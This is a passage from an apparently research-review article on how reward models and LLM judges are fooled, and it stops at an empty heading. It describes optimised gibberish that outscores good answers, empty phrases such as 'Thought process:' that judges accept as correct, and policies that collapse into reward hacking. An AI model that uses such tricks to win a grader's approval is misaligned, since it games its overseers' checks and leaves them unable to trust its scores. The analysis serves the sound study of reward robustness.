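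Tiwari and colleagues attribute the larger Skywork model's resistance to its scale. They suggest that its representations are more distributed and so harder to exploit by adding a few tokens. This is the fairest comparison of sizes in the study because the two Skywork models share a family, but it uses one model of each size and eight solutions per contest.

The search may also have worked badly on the larger model. With one optimised token added, the model's average score on the 2024 problems was 0.222, below the 0.287 it gave with nothing added. The longest block averaged 0.346, slightly less than the 0.352 for a block half as long. An effective search should have done at least as well with the longer block, because it had more tokens to optimise. These results suggest that the search got stuck, in which case a better one might find text that raises the scores much further.

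The small Skywork model and the Qwen model were tested under different conditions and differ in size, family and training objective, so comparing their results cannot show which difference mattered. The Skywork models estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score as the solution's score. The Qwen model is trained to find the first wrong step, so they used the lowest score of any step, which the added text can raise only by raising all the weak steps at once. They also placed the text before the solution for the Qwen model and after it for the Skywork models.

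The two 7-billion-parameter models differ in which errors they penalise, despite being the same size. Tiwari and colleagues inserted false assumptions into solutions without any optimisation, which lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average and the Skywork model's by only 0.15. Removing the question had the opposite pattern, lowering the scores by 0.07 and 0.20 respectively.

The gradient search had found no text that fooled the Qwen model, but this also didn't protect the model from a policy trained on its scores. Within 100 training steps, the policy had collapsed to a single introductory sentence with no mathematics in it. The Qwen model gave the sentence a perfect score because it contained no wrong step, while the policy's accuracy fell to zero.

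### Why extreme scores are possible

The score of a scalar reward model is r = w · h, which can also be written as

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ

Here ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the weight vector and the hidden state, and θ is the angle between them. The sigmoid that turns score gaps into probabilities is part of the training loss and doesn't limit the score. A text can get a very high score because its hidden state is unusually long or points unusually closely along w. For example, if w has length 1 and a good answer's hidden state has length 40 and a cosine of 0.25 with w, the answer scores 10. A text whose hidden state has the same length but points exactly along w scores 40.

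Many networks rescale the hidden state before the final layer, which limits the vector's length and therefore the score. But nothing in the training sets that limit near the scores of good answers.

The Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the differences between answers in the training pairs. This is visible in how a training pair changes w:

change in w ∝ (1 − P) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

P is the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Each pair moves w along the difference between two hidden states. If the hidden states in the training pairs never differ in some direction, w keeps its random starting value in that direction. A text whose hidden state has a large component in that direction gets a high or low score by accident. This account is simplified, because in real training the rest of the network changes too and common optimisers rescale the updates, but it would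 explain why two reward models trained on the same pairs disagree about strange answers.

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The effective rank of these states, roughly the number of directions over which they spread, was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench, which the model had not seen. The new text therefore produced hidden states in directions that the training data had used little or not at all. Because RM-Bench consists of ordinary answers, optimised gibberish presumably strays much further from the directions used in training.

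Hong and colleagues explain overoptimisation mainly by the length of the hidden state. When a reward model ranks a pair of answers correctly, doubling the length of both hidden states doubles the gap between the scores and lowers the loss, even though the model judges the answers no better. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by lengthening hidden states, and they found that the lengths became more and more spread out. On unfamiliar answers the lengths are unstable, which makes the scores unstable too.

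To test this, they compared several training losses. A variant that should spread the lengths further gave less accurate reward models than the standard loss. A penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in each batch towards zero improved accuracy. The standard loss depends only on score gaps, so it does not constrain that sum. Removing the influence of length altogether made the reward models worse in every test, so length must carry some useful information.

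These comparisons support the explanation but don't rule out others. The penalty acts directly on extreme scores, so it may help for reasons unrelated to the hidden states' length. It also didn't improve an 8-billion-parameter model's overall score on RM-Bench, which stayed at 70%. With the strongest penalty, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on the hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on the easy pairs, where the right answer does. The penalty seems mostly to have weakened the model's preference for attractive style.

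Hong and colleagues also measured accuracy mainly on answers from other language models. They used a reward model as a stand-in for true quality and measured how well other reward models agreed with its rankings. For a model trained with the standard loss, agreement fell from 0.705 to 0.587 (where 1 is perfect) when the answers came from language models absent from its training data. Such answers are a much milder test than text optimised against the reward model itself.

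Gibberish can reach a score of 43.8 because the scores have no upper limit, but an attack can also succeed when scores are bounded. Process reward models give scores between 0 and 1, and optimised text still raised the score from the smallest of them from 0.237 to 0.954. An attacker's text only has to score higher than a good answer, and compressing all scores into a fixed range doesn't change their order, so the same gibberish would still score higher.

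### Whether the mechanism should weaken with size

This mechanism gives little reason to expect larger reward models to be safer, because the final layer works the same way at every size. A larger network usually has more numbers in its hidden state, and so more directions that the training pairs may leave unconstrained.

Better accuracy may push a reward model's scores further apart. Widening the gaps lowers the model's loss only until its confidence matches its accuracy. If the gap is the same for every pair, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1 points for a model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and 2.9 points for one that ranks 95% correctly. The wider spread doesn't necessarily make the more accurate model easier to fool, because the gap between good and bad answers also grows.

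Hong and colleagues found that, within each model family, the advantage of their penalty over standard training grew with model size. If the penalty works by correcting the spread of hidden-state lengths, then that spread reduces accuracy more in larger models. However, larger models may make better use of any improvement in training, and the result again concerns ordinary answers.

The best reason to expect larger reward models to be somewhat more robust is that reward models already score most gibberish low. No rater compared random tokens with anything, yet both of Zhang and colleagues' targets scored them far below good answers, so what the models learned from ordinary pairs extends to most nonsense. A larger model might extend it further and leave fewer high-scoring exceptions. An attack would then need more attempts to find one, although it could still succeed eventually. Bukharin and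 colleagues' results for the 27- and 340-billion-parameter targets would fit this, but they measure only the success rate of the finished attacks. A better test would be to count the scored answers that the attacking policy needed before it started to succeed, because fewer exceptions should raise that number.

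## Empty answers that fool generative reward models

A blank space or the word "Solution" is enough to get a wrong verdict from many generative reward models. Finding these answers requires no search, whereas it took a specially trained policy to write gibberish that a scalar reward model scored above GPT-5's answers.

### Grading against a reference answer

When a question has a known answer, a developer can write a program that compares the policy's final answer with the reference. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they can fail to recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that they missed 14% of correct mathematics answers on average. Developers therefore sometimes use a generative reward model, or judge, as a more flexible grader. It reads the question q, the reference answer a* and the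 policy's response o, and returns a verdict:

J(q, a*, o) → YES or NO

The policy earns a reward of 1 if the judge answers YES and 0 if it answers NO. Judges often accept wrong answers, even though the prompt contains the right answer, which seems to make the task easier than rating an open-ended answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a comparison on 500 mathematics problems in which a judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and a program accepted none.

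*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse problem, noticed when a training run collapsed. A 7-billion-parameter policy was learning from the verdicts of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and by the end 94% of them consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the policy's empty responses correct. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reports similar collapses with a 30-billion-parameter judge, where 88% of the wrongly accepted responses contained no text.

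Suppose a judge accepts an empty phrase with probability f and the policy's honest attempts with probability p. The phrase earns more reward on average whenever f is greater than p, so a phrase with f = 0.9 earns more than honest attempts that the judge accepts less than 90% of the time. One such phrase is enough for the policy to exploit, so the judge's highest acceptance rate for any empty phrase matters more in training than its average rate across phrases.

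### Ten answers without content

Zhao and colleagues then tested judges on ten fixed responses. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The roughly 18,000 questions came from two general-knowledge sets and three mathematics sets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder school mathematics) and problems from the AIME contest. The prompt told the general-purpose judges to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every YES was a clear mistake.

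The table gives the false positive rate averaged over all phrases and test sets, and the rate for the worst combination of the two.

| Judge | Parameters | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 8B | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
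| Claude 4 Sonnet | Undisclosed | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 1.5B | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 7B | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM (retrained by Zhao and colleagues) | 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM (retrained by Zhao and colleagues) | 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The paper's text says that bare punctuation fools GPT-4o up to 35% of the time, but its detailed results show that a blank space produced that figure, on GSM8K (35.9%). The highest rate for a punctuation mark is 24.4%, for a colon. Opening phrases fool the model more often. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 53.6% of the GSM8K questions.

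The specialised judges, trained for this kind of grading, do better on average but can fail badly on a single phrase. On AIME problems, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. GPT-4o is also sensitive to exact wording. On GSM8K, it accepted "Solution:" for 36.6% of questions and "The solution" for 7.6%. Because the ten phrases tested are a small sample of the empty answers a policy might try, a low acceptance rate on them is only modest reassurance.

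### Seven sizes of one judge

Zhao and colleagues ran the same test on seven Qwen2.5 models. They published exact false positive rates for two of the sizes and plotted the rest. The table shows these results alongside accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary grading tasks.

| Parameters | False positives on empty answers | VerifyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Lowest of all | 55.2% |
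| 1.5B | Much higher | 84.0% |
| 3B | Much higher | 88.4% |
| 7B | 12.6% | 89.1% |
| 14B | Low, like 7B | 92.4% |
| 32B | Higher again | 93.3% |
| 72B | 66.8% | 94.3% |

As model size increases, the false positive rate rises, falls and rises again, while accuracy on ordinary answers improves at every step. The smallest model's low rate is weak evidence of robustness, because its verdicts barely agree with those of human graders, and even a useless judge that always answered NO would have a false positive rate of zero.

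Among the usable sizes, the 72-billion-parameter model is about five times as easy to fool as the 7-billion one. Other families don't show such a jump. Llama 3 accepts empty answers most of the time at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues reran the ten phrases on newer models, Qwen3 at 4 and 30 billion parameters and Llama at 3 and 70 billion, using four test sets. They counted the questions for which a judge accepted at least one phrase. The larger model did better in six of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points. The largest gap was on AIME, where the rate fell from 86% for the small Llama model to 33% for the large one. On general subjects, Llama's rate rose from 28% to 46%. The two Llama models differ in release as well as size.

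### Why a larger judge might do worse

To explain the Qwen2.5 curve, Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that the smallest model compares the texts literally and rejects almost everything, the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models detect loose similarities but can't check them, and the middle sizes compare carefully. They suggest that the largest models tend to solve the question themselves, compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's response, and answer YES because those two match. Zhao and colleagues had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this.

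As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge only the response and the reference.

| Test set | 7B, with → without question | 72B, with → without question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.8% → 0.7% | 87.6% → 0.0% |
| MATH | 22.1% → 6.1% | 78.7% → 2.8% |
| AIME | 3.9% → 0.0% | 54.0% → 0.0% |
| General subjects (Multi-subject RLVR) | 9.0% → 0.2% | 51.4% → 4.9% |
| General subjects (NaturalReasoning) | 15.2% → 2.3% | 62.3% → 50.1% |

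The drop in mathematics fits the hypothesis, since a judge can't solve a question it hasn't seen. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why the large judge still accepts half of the empty answers on NaturalReasoning. It also fits Llama 3 poorly, because the 8-billion-parameter version accepted 82% of empty answers on AIME, where it could surely solve very few of the problems.

Without the question, the larger judge is no easier to fool than the smaller one on any of the mathematics sets. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues, who also left the question out, got a different result with Qwen2.5. They tested judges on 471 mathematics problems with several kinds of worthless answer. The table gives the judges' false positive rates for empty symbols, such as a single bracket, and includes Qwen's mathematics models and models that DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering.

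| Parameters | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3.4% | 44.4% | 23.6% |
| 7B | 8.3% | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| 14B | 0.9% | – | 4.5% |
| 32B | 2.1% | – | 7.0% |
| 72B | 0.4% | 18.9% | – |

Larger judges are mostly harder to fool here, though not at every step up in size. One kind of fake answer, built around an explanation, fooled the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 16.6% of the time but never fooled the 14- or 72-billion-parameter ones. The kind of model matters more than its size, since the mathematics model with 72 billion parameters accepts empty symbols more often than the ordinary one with 1.5 billion.

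So one line in the prompt can decide whether the larger judge looks more or less robust. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which tested 15 attacks and 8 defences, reports that robustness is highly sensitive to the prompt template and the choice of model. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), which screened 863 works and reviewed 45, defines a judge's output as a function of both the model and its context, meaning the instructions, criteria and examples in the prompt. By that definition, a false positive rate describes a model and prompt together, and a comparison of model sizes under one prompt may not hold under another.

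Gupta and Joshi conclude that larger judges are not reliably safer, but they cite Zhao and colleagues for this, so their review adds no independent evidence about the effect of size.

### Retraining the judge

To make a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues started with the training data of Multi-sub RM, 160,000 answers that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had graded. They added 20,000 answers that were almost empty. For each one, they had GPT-4o-mini solve a question step by step, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it NO. A typical example is a sentence stating that "we need to find the mode, median, and average". None of the ten test phrases appeared in the data.

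The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge, Master-RM, accepts 0.1% of the empty answers, compared with 12.6% for the Qwen2.5 model it started from. Most of that improvement doesn't depend on the added examples. Multi-sub RM, trained from the same base model on only the 160,000 ordinary answers, accepts 1.1%. Its training labels came from a judge that accepts two-thirds of empty answers, but it still learned to reject most of them, presumably because few of the graded answers were empty. The added examples mainly improved the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

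Master-RM scores higher than its base model on VerifyBench at both sizes (94.5% versus 89.1% at 7 billion parameters, and 95.2% versus 93.3% at 32 billion), so retraining didn't simply make the judge reject more answers. The larger version is slightly easier to fool with empty answers (0.8%), almost entirely because of its results on NaturalReasoning. With one training run at each size, this small difference is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

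The near-zero rate also doesn't hold for every worthless input. When Li and colleagues tried a large pool of other short inputs on the 7-billion-parameter Master-RM, it accepted at least one of them for 2–10% of the questions, depending on the test set. This is a harder test than an average over ten phrases, and most general-purpose judges accepted at least one input for nearly every question.

### From a small judge to a large reward model

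Li and colleagues also found that inputs identified on a 3-billion-parameter judge raised the scores that a 70-billion-parameter reward model gave. With the attack, the larger model rated 80.9% of bad answers at least 4 out of 5, compared with 37.7% without it.

A developer therefore can't assume that a large reward model is safe just because an attacker has access only to small ones. The two models shared a weakness even though one is more than 20 times larger than the other and they give their verdicts differently. But both belong to the Llama family, and the test covered only one large model and 100 answers. Bukharin and colleagues found little transfer between the large reward models they attacked, so shared weaknesses may depend on a common base model. Li and colleagues didn't test smaller reward models from the same series, so size may have reduced the effect without removing it.

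### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge of any size can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which might help it notice that the response is empty. In the main test by Zhao and colleagues, the general-purpose judges answered YES or NO directly. In a further test, four of them reasoned step by step, and the majority of five verdicts from each judge counted, so this comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of voting.

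| Judge | GSM8K, direct → reasoning | MATH, direct → reasoning | AIME, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → about 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → about 57% |

Reasoning made the small Qwen2.5 judge much easier to fool on school arithmetic, but it made the small Llama judge much harder to fool on contest problems. On the two general-subject sets, reasoning made every judge except Qwen2.5 7B harder to fool.

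With reasoning, all four judges accept the most empty answers on the easiest mathematics set and the fewest on the hardest, and the larger model in each family accepts more than the smaller one on all three sets. The share of problems each judge can solve would be expected to vary in roughly the same way. These results therefore support the idea that judges solve the problem themselves without checking the response, and they support it better than the direct verdicts do. If that is right, reasoning gives judges more chance to make this mistake, and larger judges make it more often because they are better at mathematics. A direct test would compare a judge's false positive rates on the questions it can and can't solve.

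Comparisons between different models are also mixed. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, accepted 6.0% of empty answers and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, but the two models also differ in other ways. In tests by Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek's long-reasoning models accepted more empty symbols than ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size, but fewer than the mathematics models. Two small xVerify judges, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, give a verdict without reasoning and accepted only 0.2%. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more opportunity to influence the verdict, but xVerify's developers trained it specifically for grading, which may matter more.

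Longer reasoning can also make a judge more easily swayed by its instructions. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that when Phi-4-mini, a small model, could write up to 8,192 tokens before its verdict, telling it to be strict cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%. Accuracy fell because the model began rejecting correct answers, the opposite error from accepting an empty response.

Reasoning may still be worthwhile for grading tasks without a checkable answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that judges that reason at sufficient length produce better policies than judges that don't reason. But with enough training, an 8-billion-parameter policy learned to write answers that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1 and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss.

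## Training a policy against reward models of different sizes

Adv-RM needed a policy trained to find answers on which two reward models disagree. Ordinary training can also fool a reward model unintentionally, because training favours high-scoring answers whether or not the scores are accurate.

This pressure can be strong. If training maximises the score minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, the best possible policy gives each answer y the probability

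π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

where π₀ is the starting policy and r(y) the score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model overrates by 5 points, and all the others score the same. With λ = 1, the flawed answer's share rises from 0.1% to 13%. With λ = 0.5, it rises to 96%. The policy needs no intention to deceive for this to happen. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat deliberate manipulation as a separate problem. They thought their models too weak for it, and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of it.

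### A large reward model in place of the raters

Finding the point where overoptimisation begins would take expensive human ratings at many stages of training, so Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, this model labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

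One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy scored a muddled description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, and its gold score was −0.34.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

The KL divergence from the starting policy is the average, over the answers the trained policy gives, of

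log(π(y) / π₀(y))

If a policy always gave an answer that the starting policy gave once in 100 tries, its divergence from the starting policy would be log 100, or about 4.6. Gao and colleagues measured distance as d, the square root of this divergence. For best-of-N selection, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so best-of-256 has a distance of about 2.1.

They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and found that the gain followed a simple formula for each method:

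Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation turns the gain into a loss. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted new results well up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fits less well near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

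For best-of-N, the curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold gain is α²/4β. Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. One figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the peak's location. The table compares two hypothetical reward models with α = 0.6.

| Distance d | N needed | Gold gain, β = 0.15 | Gold gain, β = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
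| 1 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 2 | about 150 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.45 | 1.13 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | −0.75 | 1.13 |

With the larger β, sampling more than about 150 answers makes the result worse. The smaller β moves that point to 24 million answers, more than anyone would sample. A better reward model can therefore make best-of-N selection safe in practice without removing the weakness.

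Reinforcement learning gives less protection of this kind because it can carry a policy much further than best-of-N does. Gao and colleagues found that it needs far more KL divergence both to improve the gold score and to start harming it, so a given distance doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods. Its peak lies at

d = e^(α/β − 1), with height β · d

This peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, it is at a distance of 2.7 and has a height of 0.82. Cutting β by a fifth moves it to a distance of 4.5 and raises it to 1.08.

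### What a larger reward model changes

Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so they could hold it constant and describe the whole effect of size through β. With best-of-N, α changed smoothly too. Both coefficients followed roughly logarithmic trends, so each doubling of the reward model's size changed each one by a roughly constant amount.

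With α constant, the smaller β of a larger reward model makes the gold score peak later. A policy can therefore train for longer against a larger reward model and reach a higher gold score before the score declines. The decline still comes as long as β is above zero. A remark in the paper's discussion of policy size can be misread as saying that larger reward models peak earlier.

Gao and colleagues also consider why there is a decline at all. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. Choosing answers by proxy score then partly selects for noise, and the expected gold gain is

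gold gain = proxy gain · V(gold) / (V(gold) + V(noise))

where V is the variance. If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls. Noise of this kind can explain disappointing gains, but not a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of its training pairs but stops being true of very long answers. On this account, the fall in β means that larger reward models judge unfamiliar answers better.

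This is the clearest evidence that size itself helps, because the proxies share an architecture, training labels and amount of data, and span a thousandfold range of sizes. But most of that range is below the size of the reward models developers use today, and the largest proxy is about the size of the small Skywork models. The logarithmic trend also can't continue indefinitely, since β would eventually reach zero and the formula would then predict no overoptimisation.

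### More comparisons instead of more parameters

Gao and colleagues found that training the proxy on more data had a similar effect to making it larger. With the proxy fixed at 12 million parameters, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though the coefficients α and β changed less regularly than they did with size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, larger proxies generally improved faster as data increased. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave no benefit over one, but 8,000 different comparisons gave a much better proxy.

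They also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust, regardless of how each reached that loss. If so, a developer could trade parameters for comparisons without losing robustness as long as the loss stayed the same, and size would matter only because it lowers the loss. They describe their evidence as weak. The results for near-duplicate pairs and search attacks also cast doubt on the idea, since reward models with similar accuracy on one kind of text often differ greatly on another.

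Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured the effect of data more precisely with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and used best-of-N selection. At all three sizes, the height of the peak followed

peak gold gain ≈ a + b · √(log M)

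This formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons is a 500-fold increase, and repeating the resulting gain would take about 4,000 times as many, or 1.2 billion. A formula that uses log M instead fits almost as well, but it implies that the same gain would take only another 500-fold increase. Aouad and colleagues don't calculate how many extra comparisons would give the same improvement as a larger proxy, so the two ways of improving a reward model still can't be compared directly.

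A developer can also collect fresh comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this k times would add β · d · log k to the final gold score with reinforcement learning. The benefit is proportional to β, so it should be largest for small reward models. They derived this from the formula, assuming that α and β stay the same after each retraining, but didn't test it.

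### Generative reward models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Both studies used scalar reward models as proxies. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used the gold-reward method with judges that compare two short stories and pick the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes, then trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its verdicts. Some of these smaller judges answered directly, and others reasoned first. In each step of policy training, the policy wrote pairs of stories, the judge picked a winner from each pair, and the optimiser made the winner more likely relative to the loser. All the models came from the Qwen3 family.

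Raychev and colleagues report Elo ratings calculated from the gold judge's choices between policies. A 100-point lead means the gold judge should prefer the higher-rated policy about 64% of the time. When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with direct judges, the five best checkpoints of each run averaged 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with an 8-billion one and 1,630 with a 14-billion one. The gap between the lowest and highest of these ratings implies that the gold judge would prefer the policy trained with the largest judge over the one trained with the smallest in about 72% of comparisons. Larger judges kept helping even when they were already bigger than the policy. The trend was less regular among judges that reasoned first, since the policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge rated slightly lower (1,437) than the one trained with the 8-billion judge (1,488).

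One run with a reasoning judge showed clear overoptimisation. The judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters. Between training steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating, on a separate scale, fell from 803 to 501. The gold judge would have preferred the policy from step 320 about 85% of the time.

Accuracy on fixed pairs was a poor predictor of which judge would train the better policy. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the direct judges did, but the direct judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. Raychev and colleagues also tried earlier versions of one reasoning judge, and a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The comparison of direct and reasoning judges doesn't isolate the effect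 of reasoning, because their training methods also differed. Each setting has only one policy run, so some of the smaller differences between sizes may be due to chance.

### Stronger policies against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy finds a reward model's weaknesses sooner. They compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and got similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

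Later results are less reassuring. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of different sizes with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and the larger ones peaked earlier. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies were still near their best at the end, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The largest policy still had the highest peak. With a direct judge of the same size, it kept improving until step 450, so the early decline depended on the judge as well as the policy.

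One study measures progress by distance and the other by training steps, and a larger policy could peak earlier in steps simply by moving faster. However, the larger policy of Gao and colleagues moved more slowly per step, so larger policies don't always move faster. Neither study establishes a firm rule, because the older one tested only two policy sizes and the newer one used only one run per setting.

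*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested larger policies, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, in a different setting. GPT-4o-mini judged which criteria on a list each medical answer met, and the policies trained on its judgments. A panel of three stronger models checked the results. All three policies reached similar scores from GPT-4o-mini, but the panel rated the larger ones higher. The larger policies still exploited GPT-4o-mini about as much as the smaller ones did, since the share of criteria it newly credited during training that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate at every size.

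*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger policies exploited the reward less in tasks that combine images and text. But the 32-billion-parameter policy still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9% with the better of two reward designs, and training it with a reward for the outcome alone made its answers worse on average. A stronger policy has more legitimate ways to raise its score, which may reduce its need for illegitimate ones, but the reward still determines which of them succeed.

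### Blind spots shared with the gold reward model

The main objection to the gold-reward method is that the gold reward model may make the same mistakes as the proxies. Write an answer's true quality as q, the error shared by both models as s, and the proxy's own error as e:

gold score = q + s

proxy score = q + s + e

The method can detect a policy that exploits e, the error specific to the proxy, because the proxy score rises without the gold score, but it can't detect a policy that exploits s, the error both models share. For example, if training pads answers so much that their quality falls by 1 point, but both models overrate the padding by 2, the gold score rises by 1 and the decline looks like an improvement.

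A proxy that copied the gold reward model perfectly would have no error of its own, so β would be zero and overoptimisation would seem to have vanished, even if both models preferred long wrong answers to short right ones. Larger proxies probably copy the gold model better, and Gao and colleagues' largest proxy had the same architecture as the gold model and half as many parameters. Part of the fall in β as proxies grow could therefore reflect greater similarity to the gold model, without a matching gain in how well they predict human judgment.

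The sponge riddle is a small example of what the gold score can miss. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy selected one that described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold reward model gave this answer 0.55, more than the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, "A sponge". The gold score on this prompt therefore rose from the tornado answer to the pothole answer, even though both are wrong.

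Raychev and colleagues found a more systematic sign in the stories from a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a direct judge of the same size. At the policy's best checkpoint by gold rating, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. A reader of several stories would presumably object, but the gold judge only compares two stories for the same prompt. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that judges may fall back on the preferences of the original Qwen3 models when stories become unlike the judges' training data, in which case gold and proxy judges would share those preferences. They also used a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare the policies trained with direct and reasoning judges. It preferred the stories from direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the gold judge's preference.

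A gold reward model can still catch many of a proxy's mistakes, because reward models often disagree about strange answers. In the attack by Bukharin and colleagues, even two models trained on the same pairs disagreed. A gold model is most likely to miss widespread biases, such as a preference for length or polish, which are also the ones a chatbot's ordinary training is likely to exploit. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured is therefore better evidence that overoptimisation happens than of how much happens. They acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

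Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a gold reward model that is much stronger than the proxy or from another family, but this makes it harder to compare sizes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the gold reward model in summarisation experiments with policies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. For policies of about 3 billion parameters, it used GPT-4.1 Nano instead because the gold model had to be stronger than the proxy. The proxies grew along with the policies, so a comparison between the two sets of experiments would mix changes in policy size, proxy size and gold model.

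### Tests with answer keys

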